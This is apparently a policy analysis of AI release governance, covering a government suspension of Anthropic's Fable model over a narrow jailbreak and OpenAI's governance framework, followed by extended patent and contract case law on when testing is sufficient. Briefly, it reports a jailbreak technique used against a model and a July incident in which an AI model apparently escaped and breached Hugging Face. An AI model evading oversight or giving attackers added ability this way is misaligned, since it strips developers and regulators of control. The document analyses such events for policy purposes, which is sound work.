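It is hard to decide how serious the discovery must be to justify a recall. Anthropic argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough, companies would have to stop releasing advanced models. That is probably right, since no developer can currently rule out narrow jailbreaks. The company now proposes scoring each jailbreak by how much ability it adds, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily people could find it. On Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would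 score low on added ability. With an agreed scale, a government could say in advance which scores justify a suspension, although companies that helped write the scale might set the threshold for suspension too high.

California's driverless-car rules offer a better way to reopen a decision. The department can suspend a permit immediately if a manufacturer misrepresented safety information or its cars pose an imminent hazard. The manufacturer can then ask for a hearing, which must take place within 21 days of the request. The suspension ends once the department is satisfied that the manufacturer has dealt with the faults. Fable's suspension lasted 18 days, so a process like California's might not have brought the model back any sooner. But Anthropic would have known the grounds for the decision and how to challenge them.

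While the models were still offline, members of Congress asked about the wider use of this power. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) warns that the order appeared to be a significant new use of export controls with consequences for the whole American AI industry. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a law requiring the process to be transparent and based on technical facts.

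### How OpenAI interprets its duties

Two weeks before the Fable suspension, OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it meets its obligations under SB 53 and the European Code. The company's older Preparedness Framework remains in force and covers practices beyond those the law requires.

OpenAI treats a single attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound on what the model can do, because people may later find better ways to use it. According to its framework, some tests can rule out a dangerous ability, and OpenAI also considers red teaming, expert opinion and more expensive outside evaluations before making a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence.

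Such a judgement lets OpenAI discount a score from a faulty test, but also makes it hard for an outsider to say that the company has broken its own rule. The framework defines severe harm with numbers, such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, but gives no number for how unlikely that harm must be before OpenAI accepts the risk.

Its main example of a safety margin is that OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out. This describes past practice, which is weaker than a promise to do it every time. Soon afterwards, METR could not robustly measure how long a task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, but OpenAI still concluded that the model was below its High threshold for self-improvement. The framework permits such a conclusion if other evidence supports it. A firm "cannot rule out" rule would have required OpenAI to show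 that the other evidence was strong enough to make up for the lack of a robust measurement.

The most useful duty in the framework is to write down why the remaining risks are acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would make that reasoning fail. In a similar document for Fable, Anthropic might have written that narrow jailbreaks were acceptable unless they gave attackers abilities that other models lacked. Officials could then have compared the Amazon report with that condition. They might still have rejected the condition, but the disagreement would at least have been clear.

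Outside review is optional, since OpenAI says only that it "may" ask external experts for help. The framework focuses on models that the company has released, and covers internal use only where a model might get around human oversight. That could include the July escape that led to the breach of Hugging Face, but probably not an employee who uses an unreleased model to plan a cyberattack.

OpenAI will decide every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's abilities have not materially changed, if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code, or if a more capable model is due within a month. The last exception saves paperwork when releases happen on time, but OpenAI expected to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October and then withheld it. If the company had skipped an update on an older model because of that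 plan, people would have kept using that model with an outdated report.

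## How patent courts decide that an invention has been tested enough

Courts have had little time to interpret California's ban on misleading statements about AI risk, which took effect only in 2026. But since at least the 1890s, American patent courts have been ruling on whether inventors had finished their work. Many of these disputes depend on the date of reduction to practice, when someone has made an invention and shown that it works for its intended purpose.

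### Why the date matters

An inventor can reduce an invention to practice without testing it by filing a patent application that describes it, which lawyers call constructive reduction to practice. *Actual* reduction to practice means building the invention and establishing that it works. BlueIron IP's *§2138.05 "Reduction to Practice"*, an annotated copy of part of the US patent office's manual, notes that evidence good enough for constructive reduction may be too weak for actual reduction. Inventors usually argue about their tests only when they need a date earlier than their application.

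An inventor may need to prove sufficient testing to win a patent over a rival. Suppose one inventor builds and tests a pump in March but applies for a patent in December, while a competitor applies in June. Under the old American first-to-invent rule, the March tests could win her the patent. Most applications since March 2013 fall under a first-to-file rule, so such contests now mainly concern older patents.

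The date can also determine who may use an invention without paying. When a company and a government laboratory work together, their contract may give each side a free licence to anything first reduced to practice during the project. To charge the government for its invention, the company has to show that it reduced the invention to practice before the project began.

### An armoured vehicle and 23 days

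*Ideal Innovations v. United States* concerned a vehicle that Robert Kocher had designed to protect soldiers from explosively formed projectiles, which pierce ordinary armour. Heavy plates all over would have made it too slow, so he put them only where the threat was greatest. His company, Ideal Innovations, then worked on the design with the US Army.

| Date | Event | Why it mattered |
|---|---|---|
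| 10 March 2006 | Some samples of armour survive test fire | Kocher's evidence that the design would work |
| 28 August 2006 | The Army orders two prototype vehicles | Possible support for Kocher's account |
| 10 February 2007 | A research agreement with the Army takes effect | An invention first reduced to practice from now on gives the government a licence |
| 5 March 2007 | A complete prototype survives test fire | The government's date for reduction to practice |

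In 2012, Kocher learned at an industry symposium that others were using his invention, and in 2017 he sued the government. Both sides accepted that he had thought of the vehicle before the agreement, but they disagreed about when he had finished it. The Army tested the whole vehicle 23 days after the agreement took effect.

In *Ideal Innovations, Inc., et al v. USA*, the trial judge, Damich (2020), applied a two-part test for whether an invention had been reduced to practice. The inventor must have built an embodiment, meaning a physical version with every element of the patent's claims (the sentences that define what the patent covers), and determined that it would work for its intended purpose. An invention that meets one requirement in January and the other in March is reduced to practice in March.

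The main claims in Kocher's patents described a wheeled vehicle with heavy armour on some areas and light armour on others, so sheets of armour tested on a firing range were not the invention. Kocher's lawyers replied that a contractor had assembled the vehicles by about 1 February 2007, and that Kocher already knew by then that they would work. They argued that the samples had shown the armour could stop the projectiles. The chassis was an ordinary commercial one with a known weight limit, so anyone could work out from the weight of the armour whether the vehicle would still be mobile. They said that firing at a finished vehicle was not the only way to prove the invention worked.

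The government argued that the vehicle was a complex solution with many variables, so someone had to test it in conditions close to real use. Damich agreed. He thought the vehicle was meant to protect soldiers while preserving mobility, and did not see how anyone could know it did both without trying it. He would have accepted simulated field conditions. In July 2020, after Kocher's side admitted it had no such test from before the agreement, he ruled for the government without a trial.

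#### The appeal

Two of the three appeal judges, Reyna and Hughes, wrote opinions in *Ideal Innovations, Inc. v. US* (2021). Reyna, writing for the court, accepted Damich's account of the vehicle's purpose but reversed his ruling. A judge can decide from the patent what an invention is for, because that is a question of law. Whether the invention needs testing and whether a given test is enough are questions of fact. A judge may not settle a disputed fact without a trial if a reasonable person could decide it either way. Reyna thought a reasonable person could accept Kocher's "rather common-sense testimony" about the samples.

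The court therefore held only that Kocher deserved a chance to prove that the samples were enough. The decision is also nonprecedential, so later courts don't have to follow it.

An inventor's testimony about reduction to practice needs corroboration from evidence independent of the inventor's own word. Reyna found such evidence in the Army's purchase contract, from which one could infer that the Army ordered two vehicles because the sample test had convinced it that the design would work.

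This inference is possible but rather weak. The Army wanted one prototype to shoot at and another to drive around a test course, and a buyer who doubts that something works may order prototypes for the same reasons. Reyna answered that the Army could want more tests even if the invention already met the legal standard, which does not require a product ready for sale. That is fair, but the contract is still evidence only that the Army found the design promising. The Army later rejected the company's proposals.

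Hughes agreed that Damich should have treated the question as one of fact, but thought the evidence would have fully supported his answer. The weight calculation was more complicated than Kocher's lawyers suggested. An employee had written that the company had "not come to grips yet" with the total weight. The limit was 33,000 pounds, and the estimate was already between 30,000 and 31,000, which left a margin of 6% to 9%.

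Hughes also pointed out that, by Kocher's own account, most experts had thought such a vehicle impossible. This claim helps an inventor show that an idea wasn't obvious, which a patent requires. But experts who believed that would hardly have accepted a test of loose armour and some arithmetic as proof that the vehicle would work. Hughes seems to have the better argument on the evidence the appeal court had.

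#### What the emails settled

The trial that the appeal court ordered never took place. Solomson (2023) explains why in *Ideal Innovations, Inc., et al. v. The United States, et al*. In May 2023, about a month before the trial date, Kocher's lawyers handed over 1,131 pages of new documents from an archive of his emails. He had given them the archive early in the lawsuit, but nobody had fully searched it. In an email of 13 February 2007, three days after the agreement took effect, someone described the first vehicle as "no where close to complete". According to another email, workers were only getting ready to put the armour on.

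Kocher's side conceded that it could not corroborate his memory of a vehicle assembled by 1 February. Without a corroborated embodiment, what the armour samples had shown no longer mattered, and the government won its licence. The company then tried to argue that nobody had reduced the invention to practice during the agreement either, but Solomson refused to let it reverse its position so late.

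Kocher may have misremembered a date from twelve years earlier. Damich said he had no reason to doubt Kocher's honesty, though he wondered why the people who built the vehicle couldn't easily prove when they had finished it. A corroboration rule catches honest mistakes as well as lies, whereas a good-faith standard would have accepted Kocher's date if he sincerely believed it.

### Beyond a probability of failure

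Damich and Reyna both relied on *Scott v. Finney*, a 1994 decision by the same appeal court. The patent lawyer Gholz recounts the facts in *How Close Is Close Enough?* (2010). The invention was a penile implant that a man could operate by hand through his skin. A surgeon placed a prototype in an anaesthetised patient, made it work, removed it and fitted an established device. The patent office's board ruled this test insufficient because it had not shown that the implant would work in actual use for a reasonable length of time.

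The court found the board too strict. Earlier implants had already shown that most of the design worked, and only the self-contained hydraulics still needed testing. The court held that tests must show an invention is useful "beyond a probability of failure", but not beyond every possibility of failure.

The court attached no number to this phrase. Read literally, it requires only that failure be unlikely, which is a low bar. A prototype that passed 20 out of 20 trials would probably meet it, although 20 trials are too few to rule out fairly frequent failures.

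The amount of testing an inventor needs depends on how many uncertainties the problem involves. The court expects careful tests in conditions close to actual use if there are many, but accepts little or no testing if there are few. In 1898, a court said that some devices are so simple and so obviously effective that building them can be enough. That case concerned a clip for a gun magazine, which Damich called "a far cry" from an armoured vehicle.

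This flexibility is sensible, since a fixed number of tests would be too many for the clip and too few for the vehicle. But it makes rulings hard to predict. Damich used *Scott* to demand a test of the whole vehicle, and Reyna used it to explain why less testing might be enough.

Gholz thinks *Scott* was too lenient. He asks why, if only the hydraulics were in doubt, the surgeon tested the device in a patient rather than on a laboratory bench. He also objects that inventions often fail in practice or wear out too soon, even when they look as if they will work. This objection is persuasive, because we learn very little about years of daily use from a short trial under anaesthetic. The ruling is easier to defend given that a patent doesn't authorise anyone to put the device in patients. If the court is wrong about whether an invention works, the usual result is that the wrong person owns a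 patent.

#### What practical people would do

Gholz prefers an older test from *Larsen v. Marzall* (1952), under which an invention has been tested enough if the results were so conclusive that "practical men" skilled in the field would risk putting it into commercial use. This resembles a reasonableness standard, but the court can look at what skilled people did as well as what they say they believed.

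In a 1972 case, an inventor named Williams had tested a system for controlling a satellite's orientation only in a laboratory on Earth. His opponent, NASA, could not convincingly call the tests inadequate, because it had been willing to adopt the system promptly after seeing the results.

The Army's order for Kocher's prototypes is weaker evidence of the same kind, because the Army bought two vehicles to find out whether it wanted more, while NASA was ready to use Williams's system. Conduct is probably most informative when the people taking the risk would bear the loss themselves.

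### Tests that satisfied the inventor

In *Harding v. Steingiser*, an inventor argued that his own satisfaction with the testing should count in deciding whether it was sufficient. Two groups had separately discovered that a small amount of a compound sold as Santowhite Crystals stops polyethylene from degrading. Samuel Steingiser and his co-inventor applied for a patent in October 1953. James Harding applied a year later, so he had to prove that he had reduced the invention to practice before they filed.

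His evidence came from laboratory tests in the spring of 1953. A colleague had worked the plastic in a hot mill for two hours to speed up its ageing, then pressed samples into plaques. A laboratory measured how well the plaques insulated and, to check for discolouration, how much light they reflected. Harding argued that the results showed, "to the satisfaction of the inventor and his associates", that the plastic would do its job in service.

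In *Harding v. Steingiser* (1963), Chief Judge Worley rejected the claim because Harding wanted the plastic as coloured insulation for electrical wire, but nobody had insulated a wire with it or shown how two hours in a hot mill corresponded to conditions on a real wire. The pigment might also change how the plastic behaved. Harding's confidence was not enough, because he had no more evidence than the court about how well the mill predicted real use.

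The decision is weak authority for the view that sincere belief can never be enough, partly because Worley also doubted that Harding's team was satisfied. In its records, the team had called the results encouraging and recommended further investigation. The two dissenting judges, Rich and Smith, thought the team was convinced. The group leader had testified that he was satisfied with the compound's technical performance, and Harding had asked for a patent application four months before his rivals filed theirs. Worley's side also won by just three votes to two, and one of the three agreed only with the result.

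The dissenters mainly objected that Worley had tested the wrong purpose. The disputed claim covered a stabilised plastic and did not mention wire. Rich pointed out that the electrical properties of a squeeze bottle or a painter's drop cloth don't matter. For those uses, the plastic only had to keep its colour and not smell, and witnesses had checked both.

Rich seems right about this. Worley himself accepted that when a claim names no use, an inventor may prove that the invention is useful for any substantial purpose, but he replied that Harding had tried to prove only one, electrical insulation. Kocher's lawyers tried to reduce what he had to prove by asking the appeal court to define his vehicle's purpose merely as placing armour on the most vulnerable areas. An inventor has less to test when the purpose is narrower, so the way a court defines the purpose often decides whether the testing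 was sufficient.

#### When one test can stand in for another

Worley would have accepted evidence that laboratory results predict performance in service in place of a test with real wire. Courts have applied the same idea to drugs. In one case that Gholz describes, the court accepted tests on guinea pigs and rats for an antihistamine meant for people, because there was good evidence that such drugs act similarly in those animals and in humans. In another, an applicant relied on a drug's ability to widen the pupils of mice. The court rejected this because other types of drug also widen pupils, so the test could not show that this one worked in the way the applicant claimed.

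The law is less settled on how close the link between a test and the proposed use must be. The patent office's board ruled in 1979 that even a strong probability of usefulness is not enough, but a year later a court accepted a "reasonable correlation" between what a test measures and the proposed use. Neither standard is fully consistent with *Scott*, and an inventor who met one of these three standards might fail another.

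A product can also run without achieving its purpose. In *z4 v. Microsoft* (2007), z4 Technologies held patents on a way to stop people from using software without permission. Microsoft argued that the patents were invalid because it had made the invention first, in a version of its Publisher program for Brazil. But the invention was meant to reduce piracy, and records of the software's performance gave the jury reason to doubt that Microsoft's version did so. The appeal court upheld the verdict against Microsoft. Reyna and Hughes later cited the case for the rule that the adequacy of a test is a question of fact.

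### What the inventor must know and what others must confirm

Patent law still requires an inventor to recognise that the tests succeeded, though not to understand why the invention works. In *Estée Lauder v. L'Oréal* (1997), a party completed tests before the critical date that eventually proved successful, but it lost because nobody recognised the success until after that date. Later experiments can help to show what an inventor had made, as BlueIron IP explains, but they cannot make up for a lack of recognition at the time.

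This requirement would reject a case that a purely objective standard would accept. The test lead signed off thinking that her testing was half done, although the logs recorded 200 sound runs, which were good evidence. A patent court would say that she had not finished until she realised what the logs showed.

Recognition is necessary, but the inventor's word alone cannot prove that the invention existed and worked. Courts assess corroboration under a "rule of reason", weighing all the relevant evidence without requiring any particular document. A colleague's testimony, a dated notebook or a customer's order may be enough. The burden of proof can also shift. After Kocher's side admitted that the vehicle worked in March 2007, Damich required them to prove the earlier date they claimed.

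Such evidence is easily lost, as Harding's case shows. His company's laboratory threw away its copies of the test results after about a year to save space. The colleague who repeated his tests kept the originals for two or three years before discarding them. Only figures copied into notebooks remained, and nobody who had run the laboratory tests gave evidence. The patent office's board dismissed the figures as hearsay. Worley was willing to assume that they were accurate, but Harding still lost because the test itself was inadequate.

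Judges can apply the rule of reason generously, since they decide how much support is enough. In 2021, Kocher won another chance at a trial, partly because of the Army's purchase contract. But the Army had signed it more than five months before the research agreement took effect, so the contract could not show whether anyone had finished the vehicle by the time the agreement began.

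## How patent courts judge continued testing and diligence

Kocher needed to show that he had finished his armoured vehicle early, but in other patent cases the inventor wants the court to find that the work finished late. American inventors can lose the right to a patent if they sell or publicly use an invention too long before applying for one. They often argue that the early uses were tests of an unfinished invention.

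A second group of disputes is about effort. Under the old rules, an inventor who had the idea first but finished after a rival could still win the patent by showing steady work towards completion.

### The public-use and on-sale bars

The public-use bar prevents anyone from patenting an invention that was in public use in the United States more than a year before the application. The on-sale bar does the same for inventions that were on sale, and a single offer to sell can trigger it. Lawyers call the day one year before the application the critical date.

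Fortuni (2000), in *Scaltech Inc. v. Retec/Tetra L.L.C. & Abbott Laboratories v. Geneva Pharmaceuticals, Inc*, recounts how the grace period developed. At first, an inventor lost the patent after any sale or public disclosure. Congress introduced a two-year grace period in 1839 and shortened it to one year in 1939.

The public-use and on-sale bars prevent inventors from taking back something the public already has, and encourage them to disclose inventions promptly. They also stop an inventor from profiting for years before the patent's fixed term begins. But inventors need some time to find out whether an invention is worth patenting. The experimental-use exception can give them more time, because the bars don't apply if someone uses or sells an invention mainly to test it.

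### Six years on a toll road

The leading case on this exception is the Supreme Court's *Elizabeth v. Pavement Company* (1877), usually known as *City of Elizabeth*. In 1848, Samuel Nicholson laid about 75 feet of wooden pavement on a toll road in Boston. He did not apply for a patent until March 1854, although the grace period was then two years. A company that later held the patent rights sued the city of Elizabeth, New Jersey, and its contractors for laying much the same pavement. The defendants argued that six years of traffic in Boston had been a public use.

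The Court ruled that the road had been a test. An inventor can try out a machine inside a building, but can test a pavement properly only on a road. Nicholson wanted to know whether the blocks would withstand heavy traffic and resist rot, which takes years to find out. It didn't matter that the public benefited from the road in the meantime, or that people could see how he had built it. The road would have counted as a test even if he had found nothing that needed changing.

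The judges relied on what Nicholson had done. He paid for the strip himself and put it beside the toll-gate, where wagons carrying five or six tons stopped and started again. The toll collector, Joseph Lang, testified that Nicholson came almost daily, walked over the pavement striking it with his cane, and often asked how people liked it. Nicholson had also notified the patent office of his invention in 1847. He sold no pavement and let nobody else lay any. If he had let Boston pave other streets with it, the Court would have treated that as public use.

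Lang's account is good evidence because it describes conduct that other people could see, and several witnesses supported it. It is limited because the lawsuit began about 20 years after Nicholson laid the strip, and because Nicholson had been treasurer of the company that owned the road.

The Court did not require Nicholson to state in advance how long the test would last or what result would end it. Six years may be a sensible time to test whether wood rots, but the same reasoning could have excused eight or ten. Without a stopping rule, the main safeguards against endless "testing" were his good faith and his continued control of the invention.

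### When an invention is ready for patenting

For most of the next century, courts struggled to say how finished an invention had to be before a sale could trigger the bar. Some asked whether the goods were on hand for delivery, and others whether the inventor had reduced the invention to practice. Later, the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, weighed all the circumstances together. Fortuni describes the results as uneven, with some judges requiring a "completed" invention and others only a "substantially completed" one.

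In *Pfaff v. Wells* (1998), the Supreme Court held that the on-sale bar applies if, before the critical date, someone had made a commercial offer to sell the invention and it was "ready for patenting". An invention is ready for patenting once the inventor has reduced it to practice, or has prepared drawings or descriptions that would enable a skilled person to make it.

Pfaff designed a socket for computer chips. He had detailed engineering drawings and an order for 30,100 sockets one year and 11 days before he applied for a patent, so he missed the one-year deadline by 11 days and lost the patent. An invention can therefore be "ready for patenting" before anyone has built it, let alone tested it. The phrase means that the inventor could have applied for a patent, which is a much lower standard than the product being fit to use.

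The exception for testing also ends. Fortuni reports the Federal Circuit's rule that experimental use stops once the inventor has actually reduced the invention to practice, and that monitoring it afterwards does not extend the exception. Inventors who know that an invention works can't keep selling it and claim that the sales are tests. The date they knew this therefore matters a great deal, and the inventors themselves are usually the main witnesses to it.

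### Three operations and a late follow-up

The surgeon Mark Barry found a way to straighten curved spines by linking the wrenches that grip screws in the patient's vertebrae, so that he could turn several vertebrae in one motion. He patented the method and later sued the device maker Medtronic for inducing other surgeons to use it. A jury awarded him about $15.1 million for infringement of that patent. Medtronic argued that the patent was invalid because he had used the method on paying patients too early.

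| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 and 5 August 2003 | Barry operates on the first two patients |
| 14 October 2003 | He operates on the third |
| 30 December 2003 | The critical date |
| January 2004 | The third patient has a three-month follow-up |
| By 1 February 2004 | Barry submits a summary of the method to a conference |
| 30 December 2004 | He applies for the patent |

Barry finished before the critical date if he knew by the end of the third operation that his method worked, but just after that date if he needed the last follow-up to know.

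In the Federal Circuit's *Barry v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2019), two of the three judges upheld the verdict. Judge Taranto wrote for the majority that the jury could reasonably believe Barry's account. A surgeon can see the spine straighten during the operation, but it may shift once the patient stands and walks. Barry's expert testified that follow-up was "absolutely required" to determine whether the correction lasted. The three patients also had the three most common types of curve, so Barry learned about a different kind of case from each follow-up. He wrote up the method for other surgeons only after seeing the third result.

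Taranto compared the operations with tests in earlier cases. One inventor had needed to try a light pole in wind and cold, and another to try pedestrian signals at crossings of different sizes and in different weather. The maker of a terrain-warning system for aircraft had needed human pilots to fly with it. None of these inventors could have learned enough from a single success in easy conditions.

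#### The dissent

Chief Judge Prost thought Barry had finished by the end of the second operation. The patent gave the method's purpose as "the amelioration of aberrant spinal column deviation conditions". Barry had testified that the correction happened in the operating room, before he locked the vertebrae in place with rods and screws. On this view, he knew in August that the method did what the patent claimed.

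Prost added that even if follow-ups mattered, the first two patients had successfully completed theirs before the critical date. The patent didn't require success with three types of curve. She also pointed out that, according to Barry's own expert, the standard for publishing such a technique in medical journals is two years of follow-up. Barry applied for his patent less than 15 months after the third operation, so he evidently didn't consider himself bound by that standard.

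The majority has the better argument about follow-up, because a patient whose spine bends back after a month has gained little. Prost's point about the third patient is harder to answer. The majority replied mainly that Medtronic had cited no evidence that two patients were enough. The majority also had to defer to the jury on disputed facts, so it did not hold that every surgeon in Barry's position would need a third follow-up.

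The third result added little evidence about the method's reliability. By the calculation for clean records, three successes out of three are compatible with a failure rate of up to 63%, compared with 78% for two out of two. The result was more useful as a first test on another type of curve, but Barry still had only one patient of each type. The court accepted that he reasonably waited for this result before deciding that his method worked, but a hospital should want far more evidence before adopting the method for all its patients.

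Prost also objected to how the majority had combined two legal questions, whether the invention was ready for patenting and whether its early uses were experiments. If an invention that still needs testing is never ready for patenting, the bar cannot apply, and a court has no reason to ask the second question. She would judge readiness by the purpose described in the patent. An inventor who wanted to test anything further, such as durability, would have to rely on the experimental-use exception and produce objective evidence of testing. The majority saw the two questions as overlapping because both depend on when the inventor knew the invention would work.

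Her approach would make it harder for inventors to postpone completion by saying they weren't yet satisfied. But the patent application may be written long after the tests, by someone thinking about what rivals might copy, so it seems a poor guide to how carefully a surgeon should have checked on patients.

### How courts tell testing from business

The majority also held that the operations fell within the experimental-use exception. Judges consider all the circumstances, and the Federal Circuit listed 13 factors that can matter:

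- **The need for the test:** whether the inventor had to test in public, whether the invention needed real conditions of use, and what kind of invention it was.
- **The conduct of the test:** who ran it, how long it lasted, whether it was systematic, whether the inventor monitored the invention throughout, and whether anyone kept records.
- **Control and secrecy:** how much control the inventor kept, and whether the people involved had to keep the invention secret.
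- **Commercial activity:** whether anyone paid, how far the inventor exploited the invention commercially, and what dealings the inventor had with potential customers.

The list has no fixed weights or pass mark, and the judges in *Barry* drew very different conclusions from the same facts.

| Sign | What happened | Majority | Dissent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Only Barry performed the method, and the staff present had an implied duty of secrecy | Strong evidence of testing | Weak evidence, since a surgeon normally controls his own operations |
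| Payment | He charged his normal fee | Incidental, because the new method earned him nothing extra | Neutral at best, and more natural for an ordinary sale |
| What patients knew | He did not tell them he was testing a technique | Not decisive, because the method never left his control | Makes an experiment less likely |
| What others knew | The evidence concerned a doctor, a nurse and an equipment representative | They knew he was experimenting | The evidence was vague or concerned something else |

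Prost also noted that Barry had kept no records showing that these operations were experiments. This is probably the most serious gap in his case. A one-page plan from July 2003 could have named the three types of curve and the three-month follow-up, and then nobody would have had to rely on his memory of when he became confident.

Medtronic relied heavily on an earlier case about a surgeon, Sinskey, who had implanted a new kind of artificial lens in eight patients before his critical date. He charged his usual fee and did not tell the patients that the lens was new, and the court held that this was not experimental use. The majority in *Barry* distinguished the two cases because Sinskey's patients left with the invention implanted in their eyes, while Barry's invention was a method that nobody took away from the operating room. Sinskey had also admitted under questioning that he did not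 regard the operations as experiments.

#### What the inventor's own word is worth

All three judges in *Barry* relied on precedents that give an inventor's stated intent little weight by itself. Under those precedents, a private intention to experiment can't make a sale experimental, and a claim of such an intention first made during a lawsuit has little value "at best". An admission against the inventor's own interest counts for much more, as it did in Sinskey's case. Inventors therefore need both a sincere purpose of testing and outside evidence of it.

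The judges disagreed about whether Barry had that evidence. Prost's criticism of the evidence about his colleagues is persuasive. The doctor testified only that she understood him to be working on a technique sometime between 2002 and 2004, and the nurse said only that using the levers was exciting. The conference summary is better evidence because Barry wrote it about ten years before the lawsuit and its timing fits his story, though a submission deadline could also explain the timing.

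When the evidence is this thin, the result may depend on who has to prove experimental use. Prost cited an 1887 Supreme Court decision that an inventor's proof of it should be "full, unequivocal, and convincing". Since 1984, however, the Federal Circuit has left the burden of persuasion with whoever attacks the patent, and the inventor only has to produce convincing evidence in reply. Cozen O'Connor's *Experimental-Use Exception* describes Medtronic's later petition for a rule that would make the patent owner prove experimental use. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2020.

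Prost's older rule would suit safety decisions better than the current one. Inventors, like AI developers, are best placed to keep records of their tests, and they have little reason to do so if missing records benefit them.

The trial judge had told the jury that "experimental use" in patent law differs from an experiment in medicine. The appeal court approved this instruction because Medtronic had suggested that it was improper to experiment on patients without their informed consent. A ruling that a use was experimental decides who keeps a patent, not whether the test was ethical or safe for the people involved.

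### Reasonable diligence

Under the old first-to-invent rule, someone who thought of an invention first but reduced it to practice after a rival could still win by showing reasonable diligence, meaning reasonably continuous effort to complete it.

Suppose Ana thinks of a new pump in January. Ben has the same idea in March and has a working pump in June, while Ana finishes hers in September. Ana can win if she was diligent from just before Ben's idea in March until she finished. How hard she worked in January does not matter, because Ben had not yet had the idea.

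An inventor can also use diligence to overcome an earlier document that would otherwise invalidate a patent. In *Arctic Cat v. GEP Power Products* (2019), a rival patent application dated from 1 April 2002, and Arctic Cat's patents had a priority date of 29 October that year. Arctic Cat could show that its inventor had the idea before April, but it also had to prove diligence over the seven months between the two dates.

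The patent office's board found that the inventor had not accounted for his own activities on about half of those days, and ruled against Arctic Cat. The appeal court reversed this finding, calling the board's standard "too rigid" (Hansen, Kestle and Ferrill, 2019, *Third-Party Testing Does Not Disrupt "Diligent" Reduction to Practice*). Most of the gap came from a period when an outside party was testing the invention. An inventor who waits for someone else's test results hasn't abandoned the project or unreasonably delayed it. Arctic Cat kept one of its two patents on this argument, but lost the other on a different ground.

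The court had taken a similar view in *Perfect Surgical Techniques v. Olympus* (2016), where the board had also focused on gaps in the inventor's evidence. The court sent the case back because the law requires reasonably continuous diligence, not uninterrupted work. Judges should consider whether the evidence as a whole shows that the inventor kept the project moving.

This is a sensible way to treat gaps, because people get ill, suppliers deliver late and some tests take weeks. A rule that counted idle days would also reward inventors for pointless activity. But a lenient rule makes it easier to explain away real neglect, so the reason for a long gap matters more than its length.

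Inventors must corroborate their diligence under the same rule of reason that applies to reduction to practice, but they don't have to document every day. If Ana sent her pump to a laboratory in May, the laboratory's records could show that the project was active while she waited, but her own testimony that she thought about the pump every evening would add very little.

The switch to a first-to-file rule in 2013 made diligence much less important. Showing that she had the idea first and worked on it steadily would no longer let Ana defeat a rival's earlier application. A patent generally lasts 20 years from filing, so most patents under the old rule will have expired by the mid-2030s. The public-use and on-sale bars remain in current law.

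#### Effort and adequate results

Proof of diligence shows only that someone kept working. In *Arctic Cat*, the outside testing counted because it explained the delay, and it would have done so even if the tests had been poor. The inventor does not need a successful test at the end either, because filing a patent application counts as constructive reduction to practice even if nobody has tried the invention.

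A team of AI testers could likewise spend every working day for six months attacking the practice network while a software fault blocked the model's commands. Their records would be excellent evidence of diligence but would show almost nothing about the model. Another team might run a sound test in one week and then do nothing for two months. The gap would count against them in a dispute about diligence, but it would not weaken their results.

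AI developers often describe their testing by the effort they put into it. Anthropic, for example, said that people had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards. That is a good answer to an accusation of neglect, but it doesn't show how likely those people were to find a serious weakness.

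## Other legal disputes over whether work was complete

Patent courts credit inventors' steady effort when judging diligence, but they require more than an inventor's word as proof that an invention works. Courts may also have to decide how much weight to give someone's sincere belief when a buyer rejects a builder's work, a lawyer says that a search for documents is finished, or investors discover that a prospectus was wrong.

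### A developer who had to approve his own leases

Peter Mattei, a property developer, was planning a shopping centre next to Amelia Hopper's land, and she agreed to sell him the land for $57,500. He paid a $1,000 deposit and had 120 days to complete the purchase, which was conditional on an estate agent obtaining "leases satisfactory to the purchaser" for the shops. Before the 120 days ended, Hopper's lawyer told Mattei she would not sell. Mattei got the leases, offered the rest of the money and sued.

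Hopper argued that Mattei had never promised anything. If he alone decided whether the leases were satisfactory, he could withdraw whenever he liked, and a contract binds neither side unless both take on an obligation. The trial court agreed with her, but California's Supreme Court reversed. In *Mattei v. Hopper*, Justice Spence (1958) held that Mattei was obliged to judge the leases honestly. If land prices had fallen and he had pretended to dislike good leases to get out of the deal, he would have broken the contract.

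Spence divided earlier cases about such "satisfaction clauses" into two groups. When the clause concerns commercial quality, mechanical usefulness or fitness for operation, courts ask whether a reasonable person would be satisfied. When it concerns taste or personal judgement, they ask only whether the dissatisfaction is honest. He put leases in the second group, although they aren't artistic, because the quality of a lease depends on so many things, including its length, the rent, the restrictions, the tenant's finances and the kind of shop the tenant will run.

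The number of factors is not a very convincing reason by itself for a good-faith standard, since courts often weigh many factors when deciding whether a driver or a surgeon acted reasonably. A better reason may be that two competent developers could disagree about the same lease. One might prefer a low rent from a secure chain and the other a high rent from a new business, and Mattei was the one who would lose money if the shops failed. The case didn't test how well a good-faith standard works in practice, because Mattei was satisfied with his leases and the court never had to decide whether a refusal was honest.

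### An uneven factory wall

In *Morin*, a court had to decide whether the appearance of a factory wall was a matter of taste. General Motors hired Baystone Construction to extend a Chevrolet plant in Muncie, Indiana, and Baystone hired Morin Building Products to put up the aluminium walls. The finish looked uneven in bright sunlight from a sharp angle, and General Motors' representative rejected it. Baystone had another firm replace the siding and refused to pay Morin the remaining $23,000.

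The wording of the contract seemed to favour Baystone. It gave the architect or General Motors' agent the final decision on "artistic effect", and left the acceptability of materials and workmanship "strictly with the Owner". But the trial judge told the jury to ask whether a reasonable owner should have been satisfied, and Morin won. Judge Posner (1983) upheld the result in *Morin Building Products Company, Inc. v. Baystone Construction, Inc*.

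He starts from what the companies would probably have agreed to if they had foreseen the dispute. A builder that lets the buyer reject work on a whim risks doing good work without being paid, so it will charge more, and the buyer will pay extra for that right only if it cares about having it. Someone who commissions a portrait wants one that pleases him, so he can reject it if he honestly dislikes it, but the manager of a steel plant can't reject a delivery of pig iron just because of how it looks.

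Posner thought the factory wall was more like the pig iron. The contract called for unpainted aluminium with a "mill finish", which the trade defines as one that may vary from sheet to sheet. A buyer who cared about an even colour would probably have ordered painted siding.

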